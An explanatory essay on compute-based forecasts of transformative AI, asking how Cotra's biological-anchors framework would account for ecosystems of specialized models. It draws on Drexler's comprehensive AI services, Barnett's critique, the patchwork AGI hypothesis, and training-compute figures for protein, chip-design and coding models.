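# Transformative AI from many specialized models, and how compute-based forecasts would count them

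## The assumption of a single transformative model

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The best-known attempt to forecast its arrival from computing power, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, simplifies the problem by estimating when one AI project could afford to train a single model so capable that many copies of it would transform the economy. The change could also come from many specialized models, each trained or adapted for one field such as protein science, chip design or software. An ecosystem is such a set of models together with the people and software connecting them.

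The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, used the term in a 2016 blog post for AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra, then an analyst there, put a number on that comparison. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she told Filan (2021) that the economy now doubles about every 25 years, and that AI is transformative if it makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years. The cause may be "a software program or set of software programs". Open Philanthropy left this vague on purpose, to avoid arguing over whether AI would be one unified program or something more distributed, as the Industrial Revolution was.

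So both the 2016 and the 2020 meanings leave the number of models open. Cotra's forecasting method fixes it at one.

### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation that a computer performs on decimal numbers. Training a large model takes so many FLOP that people compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take two OOMs more compute.

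Training compute is the FLOP used to train a model, which involves feeding it examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Running compute, also called inference compute, is the FLOP used to run the trained model. Training takes far more compute than a single user's session. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, estimated that training GPT-3 on the sort of machine that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years.

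Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, their existing hardware supplies twice the effective compute. Forecasters need this adjustment because hardware and algorithms improve at the same time.

### How the 2020 forecast works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) addressed two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a single project could afford that much. A 2022 guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, covers both questions.

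Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra started from the size of the human brain, which she took as proof that general intelligence is possible. The brain has around 10^15 synapses, each fires roughly once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP, which gives 10^15 FLOP per second. She added one order of magnitude for her model because, on her reading, human designs tend to do worse than evolved ones by a couple of orders of magnitude, but a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. Running the model would therefore take 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second (for a reader, three or four words).

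To get from running compute to training compute, Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model for one subjective second. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α are constants estimated from theory and earlier training runs, and K·P^α is the number of separate pieces of feedback a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of data in each piece, or roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Training compute is proportional to H, so a task whose results take a thousand times longer to show needs a thousand times as much compute to learn.

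Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. She therefore made three versions of the brain-sized neural network, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three cruder analogies. The medians below come from Epoch AI's guide.

| Anchor | What it takes as the measure of training | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
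|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for the three together |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | H up to about 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | Brain-scale running compute, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
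| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra extrapolated three trends for the second half. Better algorithms would halve the training requirement every two to three years. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, starting from what Astral Codex Ten puts at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

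If a transformative model required 10^33 FLOP to train, training it in 2020 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. That cost falls below $200 billion around 2040 if the price of compute and the amount required each halve every two and a half years. By then the largest training budget would have grown enough to cover it, so the forecast for this requirement is about 2040. Cotra repeated the calculation across her whole distribution of requirements and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

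Assuming a single model keeps the calculation short, because the forecaster only has to find the year when one project's budget covers one training requirement. Someone forecasting an ecosystem of models has to decide how many models it contains, which of them share an expensive base model, who pays for each, and which must be ready before the ecosystem is transformative. There is no obvious biological anchor for any of these decisions.

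Cotra told Filan that the single model was a proxy, chosen because it was concrete enough to yield a median, and that "a bunch of different specialized models" might cause the change sooner. A lack of data or training environments might delay it. She thought these considerations mattered less than the uncertainty within her forecasting model, where the compute requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought an ecosystem of interacting projects might be more likely than a single training run. She first used the single run as an upper bound on the date, then found reasons to treat it as a lower bound too, and settled on using it as a central estimate.

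That position is slightly uncomfortable, because an upper bound is a different claim from a central estimate and is much easier to defend when the forecaster doesn't especially expect the modelled event.

### Karnofsky's defence: a bound on the date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the easier claim, that the report bounds timelines, and accepts most of the standard criticisms of the report, including the one discussed here. He says that it "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on very hard tasks, and that they almost certainly won't.

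He guesses instead that narrow systems would prove useful at a few things, as voice recognition, translation and search already had. Their success would bring in money, attention and data about how people work with AI, and companies would build different systems into different parts of the economy. Larger training runs and better designs would make those systems less narrow over time. Eventually "some combination of AIs" would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without a single "master run."

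Karnofsky uses Cotra's report to judge by when the absence of transformative AI would surprise him. He doesn't read its median as the most likely year, because the framework omits factors that are almost certain to matter, whereas a climate model includes each major factor and produces a best guess. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 a project could afford nearly the largest training run anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to work on everything else. Karnofsky puts the probability of transformative AI by then at 50%. He puts it at two in three by 2100, when a project could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed, and at 10% or more by 2036.

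He also thought the omission of ecosystems made the report too cautious, if anything. Karnofsky's plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests that developers might integrate many customized systems to automate science without an "astronomically expensive" training run. Systems that fall short of that could still bring a giant run forward by earning money to fund it or by helping researchers make compute cheaper.

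Whether a bound derived from one enormous model also holds for many smaller ones depends on whether the enormous model would work. If it would, somebody could buy transformative AI in that form by 2060. A cheaper ecosystem of smaller models could only make the date earlier, and a more expensive one would not change the bound, because the single model would still be available.

But Karnofsky grants that the single run might fail. Setting up trial and error for something like scientific research could be prohibitively difficult, and some tasks may not be learnable that way at any scale. The ecosystem would then be the only route left, and the bound would apply to it only if all its models together needed no more compute than the single model would have. Karnofsky doesn't argue that they would. His picture of many customized systems makes it plausible, since each one can skip the hardest tasks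 and so needs less compute, but there may be a great many models, and their total could still exceed the bound.

Cotra's own figures give a sense of how much room there is. Cotra thought that networks trained on short-horizon problems could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable labour that people do. Her worked example is customer service:

1. Train a language model on general text from the internet.
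2. Train it further on transcripts of real calls.
3. Let it answer live calls, perhaps with a person ready to take over.
4. Improve it with reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, using customers' or supervisors' ratings as the score.

This is a specialized model in all but name, and she went on to list others: personal assistants, research assistants, code completion.

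Assume that training each specialist takes 10^32 FLOP, the short-horizon median. This is a high estimate, because the figure is for a brain-sized network. A single model needing the long-horizon 10^37 FLOP would then use as much compute as a hundred thousand specialists, and one needing the medium-horizon 3 × 10^34 FLOP would use as much as about three hundred. If the single model needed only the short-horizon 10^32 FLOP, training a second specialist from scratch would exceed that total. The bound is therefore safest for late dates, which depend on the largest runs, and weakest for early dates such as 2036, which depend on the requirement being low.

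Cotra's report continued to consider the long horizon because she suspected that transformative impact might require abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. If she was right, no collection of short-horizon specialists would be transformative. The ecosystem would need at least one model that took about as much compute to train as the single transformative model, and its total would exceed the bound by the compute used to train the other models.

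The framework can be kept if its inputs are changed. In her post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". A commenter there argued that people who disagree about bottlenecks should change the distribution of compute requirements and keep the rest of the framework. Someone who expects transformative AI to come from an ecosystem of models could do the same, lowering the requirement by a few orders of magnitude. This works as long as one number can represent the whole ecosystem, but that number would leave out the most important details, such as how many models it covers and whether they all have to exist at once.

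### How the forecast had fared by 2026

Alexander revisited the report in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks its structure held up well. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and effective compute has been a workable measure of it. He also thinks its headline date, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible, and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

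The error was mostly in one input, the growth rate of effective compute. Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. (Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's to include AI speeding up its own development.) Both had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone rose 3.6-fold, coincidentally the same figure, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, where the forecasters had assumed a gain of 30%. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030. This shows how sensitive such models are to a growth rate, but it does not confirm the forecast, since transformative AI has not arrived. The comparison also does not test the single-model assumption, because the old and corrected forecasts share it.

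The faster growth reduces how much that assumption can matter. If an ecosystem needed ten times the compute of the single model, making up the difference would take almost two years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but about one year at 10.7-fold. If the recent rate continues, even a large error in estimating the ecosystem's total compute would move the date by less than many other uncertainties do.

Cotra made this mistake because she based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition and then assumed a slower rate than it had found. The study showed that the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, but she reasoned that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear benchmarks that they can attack directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research pointed the other way, finding that the rate varies by an order of magnitude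 with the difficulty of the task and is faster at the frontier, where more remains to improve, than on an old and easy benchmark. If that pattern holds across domains, a forecaster can't convert physical into effective compute at one rate for a whole ecosystem, because the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall at quite different speeds for specialists in mature and new fields.

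## Three ways many models could share the work

The compute an ecosystem needs depends on how developers make its models and what those models have in common. Suppose a company wants AI for protein science, chip design and customer service. It could train a separate model from scratch for each field. It could train one broad model and give copies of it further training in each field. It could also use a general model to split jobs into parts and pass some of them to specialists.

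When teams train specialized models from scratch, each team collects data from its own field, designs a network to suit the data, and adjusts the network's parameters from random starting values until it performs well enough. The teams may use the same chips and published methods, but they don't share trained parameters. People and ordinary software connect the results. For example, a chemist copies the output of one program into the next, or somebody writes a script to do it. Much of AI still looked like this in 2019, when Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* described separate networks for recognizing faces, classifying images, playing Go, translating languages and predicting the properties of molecules. The drawback is that models repeat the same learning, so a model for contracts and a model for medical notes would each have to learn English.

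A base model avoids that. The developer trains it once on a very broad collection of text, images or code, then copies its parameters and continues training each copy on material from one field. This further training may use examples of the desired output, which is called fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning. The developer may also compress the copy so that it costs less to run. Cotra's customer-service model would be made this way. The specialists share whatever the base model learned, including its mistakes, but they don't have to be connected once they are in use. For example, a legal specialist and a medical one built from the same base model can serve entirely separate customers.

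When a general model is in charge, the models have to communicate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a financial report. An agent here is a model that can take actions such as searching the web or running code.

1. Agent A receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
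3. Agent D runs code on the figures to look for trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The four agents may share no parameters, but they need a common format for requests and replies, which standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent provide. Someone has to train the general model, including to delegate, and any specialists that don't exist yet.

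One ecosystem can combine all three approaches, because training from scratch and adapting a base model are ways of making models, while coordination is a way of using them. A coordinating agent could call specialists made either way. In a compute forecast, the total training compute depends mostly on how the specialists were made. The coordinator adds its own training compute, plus the running compute it uses for planning and messages.

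### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote his report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to people who pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Examples include translating a document and planning a route for the software that drives a car.

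Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, because no fixed list of services can cover every task someone might want. Unlike a person, who changes their own brain by learning to program, a computer system can produce a new capability in a separate program without changing itself. Developing AI can therefore be a service like any other, and a set of services becomes general once it includes developing new services.

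That service would consist of narrower ones. Some systems would interpret the client's request and ask for clarification. Others would propose designs, build and train candidates, search them for flaws, and test them before release. Developers would then pool data from all the copies in use to train an improved version. None of these systems has to be general, and the finished translator doesn't need to be able to build translators.

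Drexler also suggests how a request might find the right service. Developers could represent tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, with similar ones close together, so that each service covers a region like a tile on a floor. A broad service covers a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built. A request that falls into a gap goes to a development service, which covers far more tasks but needs data, compute and time on first use. AI research systems are a further fallback. They are broader still, need more resources, and search for new designs and training methods. As evidence that such matching works at scale, Drexler points to Alibaba, which used it to recommend products from among billions of items. The example supports the lookup step, but has little bearing on whether a model is competent at an unfamiliar task, which is harder to judge than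 whether a shopper will like a product.

Drexler argues that AI development can become automatic. If advances in AI let people gradually automate all human tasks, they will also gradually automate AI development, which consists of human tasks, and speed it up. The argument depends almost entirely on that premise, which Drexler presents as a hypothesis. It does show that such a speed-up wouldn't require a single system that rewrites itself.

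Drexler expects the parts to remain distinct because knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. Someone can learn organic chemistry without learning financial management, so different people can learn the two in parallel, and he sees the same advantage for machines. He argues that merging the day-to-day work of both into one opaque system would only reproduce the division of labour inside it.

If Drexler is right, an ecosystem could become transformative before most of its specialists exist, provided that its development services can build the missing ones quickly. A forecaster would then need to estimate the effective compute it takes to train models that perform those services well enough, and the compute it takes to build each missing specialist. This may not bring the date forward, because AI research may require a model that takes about as much compute to train as the single transformative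 one.

### Barnett's objection and Drexler's update

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, reconsidered the report in 2023 in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services). He had understood it to mean that, for each task in the economy, somebody would train a model from scratch with the least compute needed. Automation would spread from the tasks that take the least compute to automate to those that take the most.

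Barnett thinks training a separate model from scratch for each task would be extremely wasteful. It might have made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but not if adequate performance on a set of tasks takes 10^25 FLOP, because a developer can train one base model with that compute and then adapt it to each task with a small amount more. Nearly all tasks then share most of the cost of automation. In his dollar example, the base model accounts for 99.9% of the cost of automating the first task.

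So he expects automation to arrive more suddenly than gradually. While the base model is too weak, almost nothing can be automated, and once it is strong enough, almost everything can be with a little adaptation. But he also thinks generality increases smoothly with scale, and he guesses that a model that could automate almost everything people do would take five to ten OOMs more training compute than one barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. If the gap is close to ten OOMs, automation would look more gradual than sudden.

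His account also changes the reason for having specialists. If one base model can learn nearly any task, developers will still use specialists because they are cheaper to run, and will compress each adapted model as far as its task allows. A translation model might need far less compute to run than one doing the work of a chief executive, where extra generality could justify the expense. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) makes a stronger claim for specialists, that no single model can be the best at every task, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for specialization.

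Barnett allows that Drexler may not have meant that each module would be trained from scratch, and parts of Drexler's 2019 report count against that reading. Drexler expected a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics, thought the best division of training between modules would be "soft", and mentioned that an existing service close to a new task could be a candidate for fine-tuning. One commenter on Barnett's post cited the report's discussion of broad knowledge in support of Drexler. Barnett answered that his point was about sharing the cost of automation across tasks. That answer seems right, because modules that borrow from one another are still quite different from a single base model that accounts for nearly all the compute. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's GPT-2, so he had little chance to see how much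 of their training models would share.

Other commenters thought Barnett had conceded too little or too much. One argued that the field had become far more unified than Drexler depicted, with three big laboratories, three big base models, and identical copies of each. Barnett replied that a highly general model can still fill specialized roles, as human assistants do. Another commenter thought GPT was broad but shallow and expected developers to keep building many domain-specific tools independently. A third recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett agreed that the services model was consistent with concentrated development, and thought base models made concentration nearly certain, since few firms can afford to train one. This matters for forecasts because a few firms' budgets could fund an ecosystem of many models.

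After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as support for his view, because general ability makes specialization easier. Developers can turn a base model into a specialist through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or even just instructions. He also conceded that a single system with broad abilities "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his 2019 argument that a general agent would be needlessly complex.

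Drexler's view of how AI systems will be organized has changed much less. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, and this idea is central to his later essays. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialized domains, and argues that being a generalist is becoming one specialized role among others. A more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, goes further and claims that systems with several components "have become dominant". Its evidence is a 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly come from such systems. That is weaker than a claim of dominance, and it doesn't establish that many different models do the work, because a component can be a search engine or another copy of the same model.

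### General ability as a patchwork

Drexler's services mostly come from deliberate development, while Tomašev and colleagues consider what happens if nobody plans the whole. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single member could.

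They think several ordinary pressures lead to this. Developers surround a model with scaffolding, software that supplies tools, domain knowledge and a set way of working through problems. Scaffolding improves the agent in its target field and may make it worse elsewhere, so two agents that use the same model can end up with different skills. Using the most capable model also costs more than most tasks are worth, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best model became much cheaper, a custom specialist might still cost slightly less. Common protocols then let agents find one another, delegate tasks and perhaps buy skills they lack.

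The change from a collection of agents to a patchwork AGI could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces a coordinating program that is much better at dividing tasks and choosing tools. A central coordinator might not be necessary. In the paper, a system that hires humans only for narrow expert or physical tasks still qualifies as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating.

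Nobody could detect such an ability by testing one model, so Tomašev and colleagues propose tests for the group. Observers would check whether a network of agents routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive fields. They would also track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions complete, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The paper concedes that there may be no clear moment when the ability arrives.

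Scaffolding is hard to account for in a forecast that counts training compute, because it creates specialists without any training. A better coordinating program could also raise what the group can do without a new training run. A forecaster could treat both as gains in algorithmic efficiency, but the usual trend lines assume that efficiency improves at a fairly steady rate, and a new coordinator might bring years of improvement at once or none.

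The paper argues for the hypothesis but does not test it experimentally. It relies on the premise that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than about three hours, which has quickly become dated. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). As single models complete longer tasks, a group of models has less to add.

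The financial report is also a weak example of collective ability. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a single model with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could produce the same report. A group adds capability only where different members are best at different subtasks. If one model is the strongest at every subtask, specialists reduce the compute needed to run the system, but the patchwork can't do anything that model couldn't. The paper's economic argument and Barnett's explanation for specialists are both mostly about that saving, and neither gives a reason to expect the largest training run to shrink.

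### What counts as one training run

The 2020 forecast compares one project's budget with one training requirement, so anyone adapting it has to decide what counts as one run. Parts belong to the same run if a single training process set their parameters together. Parts that developers trained separately are separate runs, even if they always work together behind a single chat window. An adapted model adds a small run of its own, but its training requirement includes that of its base model, because nobody could have made it the same way without a base model.

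A mixture-of-experts model resembles an ecosystem inside a single network. Some of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or part of one). Drexler cited a 2017 Google translation system with thousands of experts, which came to specialize in different features of language without anyone assigning them. He took this as a sign that machine learning tends towards a division of labour.

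*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far experts divide up whole fields. It ran five recent models on nine sets of problems from areas such as mathematics, medicine, law and software, and recorded which experts the router chose for every token. From this it calculated a domain isolation score, which is 0 if a field uses experts in the same pattern as the other fields and 1 if it uses entirely different ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored between 0.37 and 0.58 depending on the field, DeepSeek-R1 between 0.22 and 0.40, and GLM-4.6 between 0.26 and 0.42. Even the most divided of these models is far from a set of independent specialists. The scores also describe only which experts the router uses, which is weaker evidence than showing that one field's experts could work without the rest.

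A mixture-of-experts model counts as one training run because one process trains the router and all the experts together. DeepSeek-R1's router picks only 8 of 256 experts, about 3%, for each token. Cotra's formula has separate terms for the compute needed to run a model and for its number of parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters can grow greatly while the compute needed to run it hardly changes, so estimating training compute from the parameter count alone gives far too high a figure.

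Wang and colleagues also report that further training aimed at the most specialized experts improved results in particular fields by 66% to 94%, using 15% of the original training resources. If that preprint result holds up, developers could make a specialist by adapting part of a model, though it would still depend on the original joint training run.

By contrast, a product that routes queries among models has one name but several training runs behind it. A small program called a router reads each query and might send an easy one to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive model. If developers trained three models from scratch, the product took three large runs. If they adapted all three from one base model, it took one large run and three small ones. Training the router adds comparatively little compute in either case.

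A product that routes each query to exactly one model can handle a wider range of queries than any of its models. Unlike a system whose models coordinate, it can't do better on a given query than the best of them. To estimate when the product could perform one difficult task, a forecaster needs only the training requirement of the model that would perform it. All the models matter for coverage, which is the share of economically valuable tasks that some available model can perform.

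Distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, and a developer may use it to produce a whole family of models in different sizes. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a distilled one took 10^23, recording 10^23 as the training requirement for the small model's abilities would understate it by three orders of magnitude, because the method needed the large model first. The total for the family therefore includes the large run, a small run for each descendant, and the compute the large model uses to generate examples. For forecasting how fast specialists will spread once the large model exists, only the small runs and the examples matter, and a firm with access to a rival's outputs may not have to pay for the large run at all.

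A language model that calls a protein-structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, relies on two training runs. The predictor was trained on protein sequences and structures that laboratories had measured, and the language model mainly on general text. In use, the language model sends a sequence of amino acids and receives the predicted positions of the atoms. Its developer may train it to call the predictor, but this changes only the language model's parameters. A forecaster who credits the pair with predicting structures has to count the compute used to train the predictor, though this may barely change the total. If the predictor took a thousandth of the language model's compute, it would add 0.1%. The predictor can affect the date much more, because the pair can do the task only once both models exist, and training the predictor required decades of laboratory measurements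 that more compute could not have replaced.

Drexler's development services would complicate this last case. Someone could ask the language model for a predictor that doesn't exist yet, and the model would gather the data, write the training code and start the run itself. The FLOP of both training runs would still count, but no separate team would have to choose the problem and raise the money for it. If the data already exist, the date depends on when the language model becomes good enough to do this and how much compute its owner lets it use.

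## What specialized models cost to train

Specialized models in biology and weather forecasting have taken about 200 to 200,000 times less compute to train than the largest general model with a published estimate, xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in 2026, but larger ones may exist, because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. When Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, it could not estimate the compute of eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It inferred the compute of several others from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

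Analysts usually estimate training compute in one of two ways. The first is to count operations. A network that uses all its parameters on every token needs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: two to run the network forward (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed they actually reach, which people often assume is 30%. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, contains estimates of both kinds. For example, the genome model Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by 6 gives 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the developers' own figure.

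In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even a "confident" estimate can be off by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 30. Errors of this size are tolerable when the gaps being measured are factors of hundreds or thousands.

### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. If the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly two orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. They trained it on laboratory-measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on about 350,000 of its own predictions.

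With that compute, DeepMind trained a model that often predicted structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It won the field's 2020 prediction contest by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* lists later adaptations of it, including one that predicts whether changing a single amino acid will damage a human protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind trained it for about 20 days on 256 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, or roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

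Developers train protein language models by hiding some of the amino acids in a sequence, or cutting the sequence off, and having the model fill in what is missing. This training doesn't require a measured structure for each protein, so developers can use far more data. Epoch AI found that the largest of these models use about ten times the training compute of specialists such as AlphaFold. The largest in *Compute-intensive models* is ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 2.78 billion proteins. ESM3 learned from structures and descriptions of function as well as sequences, and it can generate proteins to a user's specifications. Its developers used it to make a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. xTrimoPGLM, from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, has about as many parameters, but its developers trained it on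 sequences alone, with 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Evo 2 is a DNA model. Arc Institute, the non-profit that led its development, says it was trained on data from more than 128,000 genomes. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model predicts whether a mutation is harmful, including in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1, without further training for that purpose. It also generates DNA at the scale of whole small genomes. These sequences look more natural than those from earlier methods, but this does not show that they would work in a living cell.

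The gap between these models and general ones does not seem to be closing. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that compute for biological sequence models grew an average of 8 to 10 times a year over six years, but Villalobos and Atanasov's 2025 update found that most of the scaling happened between 2017 and 2021. Since then, by Epoch AI's best fit, compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for specialists such as AlphaFold, compared with about fivefold for frontier general models. Each of the two protein model fits uses fewer than 20 models, and the plausible range for the specialists' rate is 1.1 to 7.4, so it is more certain that growth slowed than by how much.

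By 2026 there were many more biology models, but none were dramatically larger. Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 released since September 2024, and the largest training runs still used about two orders of magnitude less compute than those of frontier general models. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs several million dollars, which a well-funded institute can afford. About a fifth of the models were adaptations, most often of ESM-2, an earlier protein language model from Meta, so biology has its own base models. Biohub distributes a newer protein language model, ESMC, with a set of roughly 16,000 internal features, each described in plain language, which help biologists see what the model has learned about how proteins are related.

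### Chip design

AlphaChip shows how hard it can be to say what a specialist's compute has bought. Before a company manufactures a chip, engineers decide where on its surface to put the large blocks, such as memory. A poor layout means longer wires, more delay and more power. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, that places these blocks one at a time:

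1. The network looks at the partly filled chip and picks a position for the next block.
2. Once every large block has a position, ordinary software fits the millions of small components around them.
3. A program scores the layout from estimates of wire length and crowding.
4. Training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely.

The developers pre-trained the chip-layout model on 20 earlier chip blocks, using 20 graphics processors for 48 hours, and then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block. The pre-training used less than 10^21 FLOP, even if every processor ran at peak speed. The developers reported that its layouts were as good as or better than those of human experts, and Google used some of them in its own AI chips.

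Other researchers disputed this. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search technique, usually outperformed it. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued that the system had benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial tool and that the comparisons with existing tools were inadequate. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped the pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped before training had converged. *Nature* investigated and did not retract the paper, but published an addendum by Goldie, Mirhoseini and their co-authors.

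Google's objection is reasonable, since a method that improves with experience will look worse if it is run without any. But outsiders couldn't repeat the main experiment, because it used Google's private chip designs. Google also has a stake in the result, as Synopsys has in Markov's criticism. A forecaster can therefore estimate AlphaChip's compute fairly precisely and still be unsure whether the system meets any particular standard of performance.

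Newer chip-design systems include adapted language models such as NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, from 2023, which started from Meta's Llama 2 and continued training on about 24 billion tokens of the company's internal documents and code. For the 70-billion-parameter version, this extra training took about 10^22 FLOP, compared with 8.1 × 10^23 for the base model. ChipNeMo could answer engineers' questions, summarize bug reports and write scripts for design software. These are different jobs from AlphaChip's, so the two models' compute can't be compared as if they had the same ability.

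### Code

For coding models, the main difficulty is deciding how much of the compute to attribute to the specialist. *Compute-intensive models* records the compute used to train several base models and the compute used in the training that followed. The figures below for DeepSeek's model come from its token counts and the 21 billion parameters it uses on each token.

| Coding model | Base model | FLOP in the base | FLOP in further training | Share in the base |
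|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-15.5B | StarCoder | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^19 | 99.98% |
| Code Llama-7B | Llama 2-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Part-trained DeepSeek-V2 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 41% |

The shares differ so much because the developers did very different amounts of further training. Microsoft made WizardCoder by training StarCoder on about 78,000 examples of instructions and answers, which mostly taught it to follow requests. StarCoder could already program because its developers had trained it mainly on code. Meta trained Code Llama on 500 billion tokens of mostly code, and its Python version on another 100 billion. DeepSeek took its general model from partway through training, at 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more.

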